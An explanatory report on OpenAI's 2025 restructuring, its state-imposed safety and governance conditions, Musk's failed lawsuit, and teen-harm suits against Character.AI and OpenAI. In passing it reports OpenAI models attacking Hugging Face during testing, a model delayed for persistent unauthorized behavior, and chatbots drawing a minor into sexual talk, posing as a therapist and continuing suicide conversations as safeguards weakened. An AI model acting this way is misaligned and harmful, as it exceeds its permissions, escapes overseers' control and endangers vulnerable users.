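California's power to block the deal was probably less certain than Delaware's because of a dispute over whether California law could govern the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation. In the 1990s California had acted against nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that those cases rested on a statute covering only health facilities. The lawyers chose not to argue the wider question while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general, and no court had to decide it.

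The December plan would also have taken away most of the attorneys general's authority over OpenAI, because a charity would no longer have controlled the business. If the business had later ignored its mission, only its shareholders could have sued, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the plan. This gave both offices reason to settle the question of control before the deal closed.

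Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan emerged but before OpenAI published it. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. In October 2025, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described an investigation lasting a year and a half, which suggests it began around April 2024.

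### What others told the attorneys general

Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked Bonta to review OpenAI's nonprofit status before the plan existed, and wrote again after Elon Musk sued the company. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* cited Musk's allegation that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of how it trained its models. In December 2024, Meta also urged Bonta to stop the conversion. It argued that if the conversion went ahead, startups could enjoy a nonprofit's tax advantages until they began to make money (The Markup (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal). Meta competes with OpenAI, so it also stood to gain if OpenAI had trouble raising money.

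Three more groups intervened in April 2025. On 9 April EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued, and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. The coalition asked for much more than keeping the existing nonprofit in control because it believed the nonprofit had already failed to protect its assets.

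On valuation, the coalition could point to Musk's February bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, which OpenAI called a sham. In January, the press had reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit a stake worth about $30 billion. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Musk was bidding for control and the stake would not have included it. But the gap gave the attorneys general reason to ask how much OpenAI was paying for control.

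OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May, ten days after the company had changed its plan. They wrote that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. OpenAI had been proposing that when the coalition filed the petition on 9 April, but the lawyers were judging the petition against the new plan, which OpenAI announced almost four weeks later.

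Later in April, a group including former OpenAI employees wrote the Not For Private Gain letter, asking both attorneys general to block the plan (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The group had studied the purpose of the nonprofit's control. OpenAI had promised, for example, that the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built, and that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and help it instead. The December plan mentioned neither promise, and without control the nonprofit could not have enforced them.

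On 11 April, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief on why the nonprofit's control mattered. They could describe from experience how the company used this structure to recruit people, and the brief called it "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". One of the twelve, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used its charter, the document setting out its principles, as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. Markov had moved to a competitor, Anthropic, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that a win for Musk could cost him a lot of money.

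Anyone still bound by OpenAI's old exit agreement would have broken it by writing such a declaration. In their letter to Bonta, the company's lawyers later quoted the brief's praise of the 2019 structure as evidence that OpenAI had always protected its mission.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and drop the caps on investors' returns. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from "civic leaders" and holding "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general.

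OpenAI had a reason to credit the attorneys general, because it still needed both offices to allow the revised deal. Jennings's office also had a reason to claim a victory when it said that the reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But the two accounts agree, and OpenAI did not claim that it had always planned to keep the nonprofit in control.

Investors had pressed OpenAI to end nonprofit control. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure. Investor pressure alone would have given OpenAI little reason to abandon the December plan, so some other pressure probably made it change course.

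However, keeping the nonprofit in control may have hurt OpenAI less than its lawyers' letter suggests. Investors still got conventional shares with no cap on returns. Two days after the reversal, The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported that, according to Altman, SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion. The attorneys general may have succeeded partly because they opposed a change that investors did not need.

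Musk's lawsuit may also have contributed to the reversal. On 1 May the judge dismissed some of his claims but allowed others to proceed, so OpenAI knew it would probably have to defend its structure in court. The reversal did not settle the case, however, and Musk's lawyer soon said it would continue.

The coalitions' contribution is harder to judge. Jennings had begun her review six months before the April petitions. She says that from the start she focused on the priority of the mission, the nonprofit's control and fair treatment for the nonprofit, much the same concerns the campaigners raised. OpenAI credited civic leaders with influencing the decision but didn't say which ones, and it had also just appointed a commission of civic leaders to advise it on charitable work. The campaigners probably made it harder for either office to approve the December plan quietly, but no public document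 shows that they changed an official's mind.

The evidence that the attorneys general caused the reversal is strong, but the record of their negotiations, which would settle the question, is not public. In October 2025 both let the revised deal go ahead on conditions OpenAI had accepted.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. He mainly argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to use the money for his intended purpose, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken that trust by turning the lab into a business.

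In November 2024, Elon Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the conversion until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing in February 2025 that his claim of irreparable harm was a stretch, and she denied the request in March. Two months later, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control after talking to the attorneys general.

Musk also tried to sue OpenAI under Bonta's authority. California's attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue on the state's behalf. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, applied to become relators, but Bonta's office refused on 14 April 2025. It wrote that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use", and that a relator should normally have no personal stake in the outcome (MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025)).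 OpenAI's lawyers filed the refusal with the federal court the next day. Musk asked Bonta's office to reconsider, and it declined again (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025)).

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence for the trust claim unclear but refused to dismiss it, so it went to trial (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). She quoted a private note from 2017 in which Brockman wrote that if the founders professed commitment to the nonprofit and became a business three months later, "it was a lie". Just before the trial Musk dropped his fraud claims, leaving two of his original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He sought up to $134 billion in damages, all for OpenAI's charity (Fortune (2026)). This partly answered Bonta's objection about Musk's personal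 stake, but it came a year after Bonta's refusal.

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed both claims. A claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust also failed, because it depended on the claim against OpenAI (Local News Matters).

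### What the verdict left undecided

The jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, or whether a charitable trust had ever existed. The Decoder (2026) found that the verdict form showed answers only to questions about the deadline. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the limit as three years. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, so the jurors had to decide, roughly, whether he knew or should have known of the alleged harm before August 2021. By then OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

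Musk wrote afterward that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", but the jury made no such finding. He might well have lost on the merits too, since most legal analysts thought his case was weak, according to a Fortune analysis during the trial.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date on which he should have known was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a ruling on an appeal. Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are also unresolved. The judge appointed a mediator for them in July, and an order that month could lead to the court considering them (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust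 claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). These remaining claims may explain the delay, since parties in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim.

The two sides presented hundreds of pieces of evidence at trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and some of the technology industry's best-known figures testified under oath. Journalists and campaigners can now quote the founders' private messages about the nonprofit. But the trial took place months after the attorneys general had finished negotiating, so they couldn't cite the testimony when deciding what to demand. The evidence could still matter, because California law generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so Bonta might not be too late even though Musk missed his deadline. Neither attorney general appears to have reopened the restructuring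 because of the evidence.

### A competitor and a public officer

Musk had to prove that his donations came with binding conditions and that he had sued in time. Bonta and Jennings could act for the charity's beneficiaries without having donated to OpenAI. They also had no competing AI company, so OpenAI couldn't plausibly accuse them of trying to weaken a rival.

OpenAI also used Musk's motives against other critics. Its lawyers told Bonta that the legal positions in the coalition's petition "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". The nonprofits and labor leaders who signed the petition had no AI company to promote, but they relied on Musk's bid and some of his legal arguments, which made the accusation easier to make.

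Musk had the determination to take OpenAI to trial and the money to do it, which few charities would have had. His lawsuit made internal documents public but changed little about the company's structure. The attorneys general changed the structure through private talks, and the public still can't see what they threatened or gave up. When they allowed the deal, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called it "hastily arranged" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)). Most Californians who agreed with him would have needed Bonta's permission to challenge it on the charity's behalf.

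## The conditions placed on OpenAI's restructuring and their first year

Bonta and Jennings let OpenAI reorganize in return for promises about who would control the company and who could stop it from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI and the California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out California's terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. Jennings announced parallel conditions the next day, and OpenAI completed the deal. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion in the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft's stake was worth $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

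### Control through the Class N shares

The Foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which are separate from its $130 billion stake. As long as it holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. Microsoft therefore can't appoint any directors, even though it owns more of the company than the Foundation does. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote on directors.

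Both states' texts call the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them. This leaves room for other shareholders to vote on removal, although the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

A larger gap is that the Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares at any time. Doing so would free the company from the charity's control, and most of the people deciding would also be directors of the company. They would still owe a legal duty to the charity's mission, and Jennings could sue if they breached that duty. The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which would probably include giving up these shares. But the memorandum doesn't let him veto the change, so he would have to persuade a court to stop it.

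The nonprofit's board lost some authority in a separate agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI announced the same day. Previously, the board was to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, a decision that would effectively have ended the Microsoft partnership. Now an independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI.

### The duty to put safety first

The company's directors balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others on most questions, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission. If a launch would bring in $1 billion but the directors doubt that the model is safe, they must ignore the money when deciding whether to launch.

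However, this duty doesn't require them to be cautious. A director could argue from the mission that an early release would benefit humanity by speeding up medical research. The company could also dispute whether a decision concerns safety at all. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in an opinion piece, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the company's articles don't define "safety and security decisions". If the company treated a cut in its testing budget as an ordinary business decision, shareholders' interests would count again.

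The Safety and Security Committee is supposed to catch such problems. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left it that year. One of the committee's first tasks was to review the safety tests of o1, a reasoning model.

The restructuring complicated the committee's position because the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority over another. The memorandum therefore requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety, and to send Bonta a copy. The committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes every threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI must notify Bonta before it materially changes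 these powers.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety.

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter says the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The attorneys general mainly made those powers harder to take away. OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework on its own, but it can't end the memorandum without California's written consent.

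### What the two states can check

California's conditions give the state more ways to follow what OpenAI does than those the Delaware Department of Justice announced.

| Condition | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board | Within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair (NFP is the nonprofit) | Within a year, at least two, including the committee's chair |
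| Notice of major changes | 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | Advance notice of significant governance changes, with no period given |
| Regular meetings | Foundation directors available twice a year, senior company staff every quarter | None announced |
| Cost of reviewing major changes | The Foundation pays reasonable costs, including for outside experts | None announced |

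The 21 days begin only when OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, so it can't use up that time by sending a vague letter. The Foundation is charged for the review, so charitable money pays for the state's experts, though the amount would be small compared with a $130 billion stake. The clause covers only the changes that require notice, so it wouldn't reimburse California for investigating an accident such as the Hugging Face attack.

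Directors who sit on both boards must also take yearly training on their duty to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers, so the directors learn this duty partly from an employee of the company they oversee.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he could try to reopen the deal, but a judge would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring after investors had put in billions of dollars on the new terms.

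### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. The announcement came seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He is also an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He can observe the company's board but has no vote.

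Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's wording. California's is less clear because of the word "current". If it means someone who was a director in October 2025, a newcomer wouldn't count, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board. If it means someone who is a director at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The second reading matches Delaware's condition, and even OpenAI's critics have accepted it. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which had petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, conceded in its *OpenAI Report Card* that the appointment barely met the requirement.

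The Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general, so the deadline is the most likely reason it appointed someone who would sit only on its own board. In July it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, although it could have met the condition by keeping either of them off the company's board.

The deadline doesn't explain why OpenAI chose Christiano. The coalition calls the appointment a public relations move, and it did come seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But Christiano was a risky choice if OpenAI wanted only good publicity. On the day of his appointment, he warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this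 risk to an acceptable level. In November, the California Attorney General used the quoted words in the complaint against OpenAI, attributing them to current and former employees.

By the coalition's count, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. If the committee's three other members from 2025 are still serving, the two independent directors are also a minority on the committee. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is a counterexample, although he returned within days.

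The coalition also alleges that some directors had conflicts of interest, citing documents from Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo reportedly held personal stakes. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when OpenAI made it independent. The stakes don't show that any of the three influenced the contract. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors at the company, but lets the company's board decide who is independent.

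### The mission and the safety teams

The coalition's *Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of dropping explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring. This would be serious if OpenAI had changed the legal text, because the memorandum preserves the mission.

The coalition hasn't shown a breach, because the memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and no amendment to the certificate has come to light. The wording has varied elsewhere. Jennings's office described the mission in October 2025 as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Five months later, the Foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, gave it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without mentioning safety. That shorter version doesn't alter the certificate, and OpenAI had already used much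 the same wording in its charter of April 2018.

The coalition still has reason to watch the wording. The company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, so a mission that didn't mention safety would make it easier to defend a risky launch as good for humanity. The memorandum also says only that the Foundation's mission will stay the same "as of the Recapitalization". It requires 21 days' notice of a change to the company's mission but not to the Foundation's, though OpenAI could hardly change one without the other because the two must be identical.

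The *Report Card* says in one place that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, and in another that it did so over roughly two years. OpenAI closed two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, so at most the other two, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, closed in the memorandum's first year. The coalition says Preparedness closed just before the Hugging Face attack, which would be poor timing at best. But closing a team doesn't show that its work stopped, and the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

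As the coalition claims, it also does not require the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. But it does require the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore probably get help from company researchers, but someone on the Foundation's side would have to ask. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee in 2025, particularly if it could hire staff. It is not publicly known whether the committee has hired any.

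### Whether the committee has stopped a release

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a model. Kolter told O'Brien that it could request delays until the company had made certain fixes, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was probably its most important decision so far. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It was not one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks of delays to parts of Astra's development and release. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it didn't restart one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI then judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

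OpenAI's account of these delays doesn't mention the committee. The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, it presumably approved the launch, but outsiders don't know what it asked for first. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by then, and OpenAI didn't answer when TechCrunch asked for his view of its safety practices.

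Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and doesn't mention the committee either.

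The committee may have contributed to both delays. A veto can also have an effect without anybody using it, if managers hold back models they expect the committee to reject. But outsiders could not tell this apart from a committee that approves everything it receives. OpenAI could make the committee's influence easier to judge by publishing how many releases it has reviewed and how many it has delayed, which would reveal little about any particular model.

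A veto over releases couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have asked whether the test environment was secure, but it is not clear whether it did.

The memorandum also did not get Bonta the information he wanted about the attack, although OpenAI had agreed to give his office timely information about its operations for their regular meetings. In November 2026, still complaining of stonewalling, he sued the Foundation and the company, but not for breach of the memorandum. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from its allegedly risky practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published technical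 and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards.

### What a public share sale puts at risk

By June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company's record on user safety, data and child protection. The sale wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control, because new shareholders couldn't appoint directors and the Foundation could keep its Class N shares even if it sold its whole 26% stake.

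Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, present this last possibility as a danger to investors, since a charity with no money in the company could still decide its future. It might help the charity's mission, because a Foundation that owned no ordinary shares would have less reason to care about their price. But most of its directors would still sit on the company's board, where they would hear from shareholders who cared strongly about the price.

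That pressure is probably the main threat to the safety conditions. Today, if the committee delayed a model, the public might never find out. Once the shares trade publicly, news of a delay could reduce the company's value by billions of dollars in an afternoon. The directors would be required to ignore this in any decision about safety, but they might find it easier to convince themselves that the model was safe enough.

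The sale could also make it harder to correct any mistake in the size of the Foundation's stake. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the sale, and to review whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. Bracy and Aguilar wrote in July that OpenAI's valuation could reach $1 trillion. If a valuation showed that the Foundation should have received 30% of the company instead of 26%, it would be owed another $40 billion at that price, and much of the cost could fall on people who had just bought shares.

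On the other hand, going public would force OpenAI to tell investors more about how the Foundation controls it. Bracy and Aguilar want the SEC to pause the sale, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. The SEC's involvement could matter because the memorandum gives Bonta no specific power over a share sale. OpenAI would have to give him 21 days' notice only if the sale changed who controls the company or weakened the Class N shares.

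## Lawsuits over harm to minors at Character.AI and OpenAI

When California let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, the company also promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers. Parents whose children had died had already sued over specific features of the chatbots their children had used. The first of these suits was filed in October 2024 against Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and the first against OpenAI followed in August 2025. Each company announced safety work on the day a family sued it.

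Character.AI has close ties to Google, a frontier developer, but is not one itself. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google, which later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Google also licensed Character.AI's technology and sold it cloud services, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. Families therefore sued Google too.

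### How a family's lawsuit presses a chatbot company

A wrongful-death suit lets relatives claim damages for a death they say someone else's misconduct caused. A bereaved parent therefore has an injury that a court recognizes, which a critic of a broken safety framework usually lacks. Families often add a product liability claim, which treats the chatbot as a defective product, like a car with bad brakes. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the company was careless. In the case against OpenAI over the death of Adam Raine, for example, his parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)).

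The best evidence in these lawsuits is often the chat log. A chatbot company may have a record of every message and of how its own software classified it. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, the company had the technical means to notice the danger, and the family can ask why it did nothing.

Families may struggle to get these records. Megan Garcia, who brought the first suit against Character.AI, told a Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets (Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). Her lawyers had read them. Courts can also order disclosure quickly. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a stalking victim's lawyers her former partner's chat logs within eight days of her lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's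 *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

Damages are a bigger threat to a small company than to a large one. If fifty families each won $100 million from OpenAI, the $5 billion total would be less than 1% of the $852 billion valuation that Stan reported in June 2026. One such verdict might ruin Character.AI. Having to hand over internal documents or change its product under a court order is a bigger threat to OpenAI than damages are. Garcia asked for a court order to change the product as well as money.

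### The ruling in Garcia's case

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. She sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida on 22 October. She alleged that the company's characters had drawn him into sexual conversations, that one had posed as a licensed psychotherapist, and that the service had no means of alerting an adult when he wrote about suicide.

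Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment. It argued that courts had consistently rejected similar claims against media companies, even over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued, as AEI explains, that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. The company had compared chatbots with other protected media, but she found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (Courthouse News), and left the question open until both sides had gathered evidence (MLex). However, she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output (Free Speech Center).

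The judge ruled that Garcia could treat the app as a product under product liability law as long as her claims arose from design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier, sold a chatbot that never checked users' ages and that told a 14-year-old life was pointless. The missing age check would be a design defect, while the remark would be an idea. But if Larkspur had trained the chatbot to agree with whatever users said, the remark could also be the result of a design choice, and the two would be much harder to separate.

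Google remained a defendant because a component supplier can be liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into a defective product. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology and essential computing infrastructure (Winston & Strawn). Conway did dismiss a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Futurism).

The free-speech group FIRE criticized Conway's First Amendment analysis as cursory (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). FIRE has a point, because people choose what a model learns and readers take meaning from its output, whether or not the software intends anything. But calling the output speech wouldn't have settled the case. The law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out that some speech has no constitutional protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot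 Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

The companies couldn't automatically appeal at that stage, so they faced months of evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that they had agreed to settle, and they also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies did not announce what they would pay.

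Miller (2026) observed in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* that social media companies facing similar claims were then preparing to fight in court. Google could easily have paid for a trial, so the cost of damages alone probably doesn't explain the settlement. Settling also kept internal documents and the founders' testimony away from a jury, and it left other courts without an answer to the question about speech that Conway had postponed.

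### What Character.AI changed

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes to its models for minors, meant to make sexual or other sensitive content less likely. It also promised a notice after an hour of continuous use and a clearer reminder in every chat that the character was not a real person. It had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases, though such a pop-up can miss users who avoid those phrases.

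On 12 December 2024 Character.AI announced a separate language model for users under 18, with stricter limits on romantic content. It added classifiers, programs that check what users type and what the model writes back. It also stopped teenagers from editing a character's replies, which had let users steer conversations past the limits. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their child had used the service and which characters they had talked to most, but not the conversations themselves.

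Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested the service nine months after the teen model arrived. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups were campaigning against such products and decided for themselves what counted as harmful. They had no comparable figures from before the change, so the teen model may have reduced the problem, but it clearly hadn't solved it.

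Character.AI went further on 29 October 2025, when it said it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November and limit their chats to two hours a day until then. Minors could still make videos and stories with characters. To find minors who had lied about their age, the company introduced its own age-estimation model, along with checks by outside firms such as Persona, which verifies identities.

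The ban avoids the hardest part of the earlier approach, which was getting the teen model to reply safely every time in conversations that could last for weeks. The ban only has to keep minors out, but it fails for any minor whom the age model takes for an adult, and it may push teenagers toward services with fewer protections. The groups ran their test before the ban, so it doesn't measure how many minors the new checks miss.

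### Raine v. OpenAI and the later cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had isolated Adam from his family as he confided in it. In October they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its instructions to its models in the year before he died, so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about suicide that it had previously refused.

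OpenAI answered in November that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It said its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The second claim only partly helps OpenAI, because it shows that the safeguard often worked but also that the conversations continued even though ChatGPT repeatedly showed signs of recognizing a crisis.

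Plaintiffs filed seven more suits that November. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers then asked the courts to handle eight cases together, of which five concerned deaths and only two involved minors. Protections for teenagers could therefore address only part of the litigation.

When the San Francisco Superior Court issued its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) on 3 February, there were twelve cases to combine. OpenAI supported combining them. Matthew Raine opposed it, perhaps because his case was the oldest and the order suspended most proceedings until a new judge took over. Combining the cases saves the families from proving the same facts about ChatGPT twelve times, but it can also delay the first trial and its public testimony.

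The number of suits kept growing, and in July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen cases could become 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who would lead the litigation for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No trial verdict seems to have followed. Conway's ruling in Florida doesn't bind the California court, so OpenAI can still argue there that ChatGPT's output is protected speech.

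Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced another suit, filed in October 2026, over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, safeguards that look for signs of distress could miss cases like his, because conversations about philosophy may contain few such signs.

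### What OpenAI changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about users in crisis and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its rules. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and a long exchange can outweigh the model's safety training.

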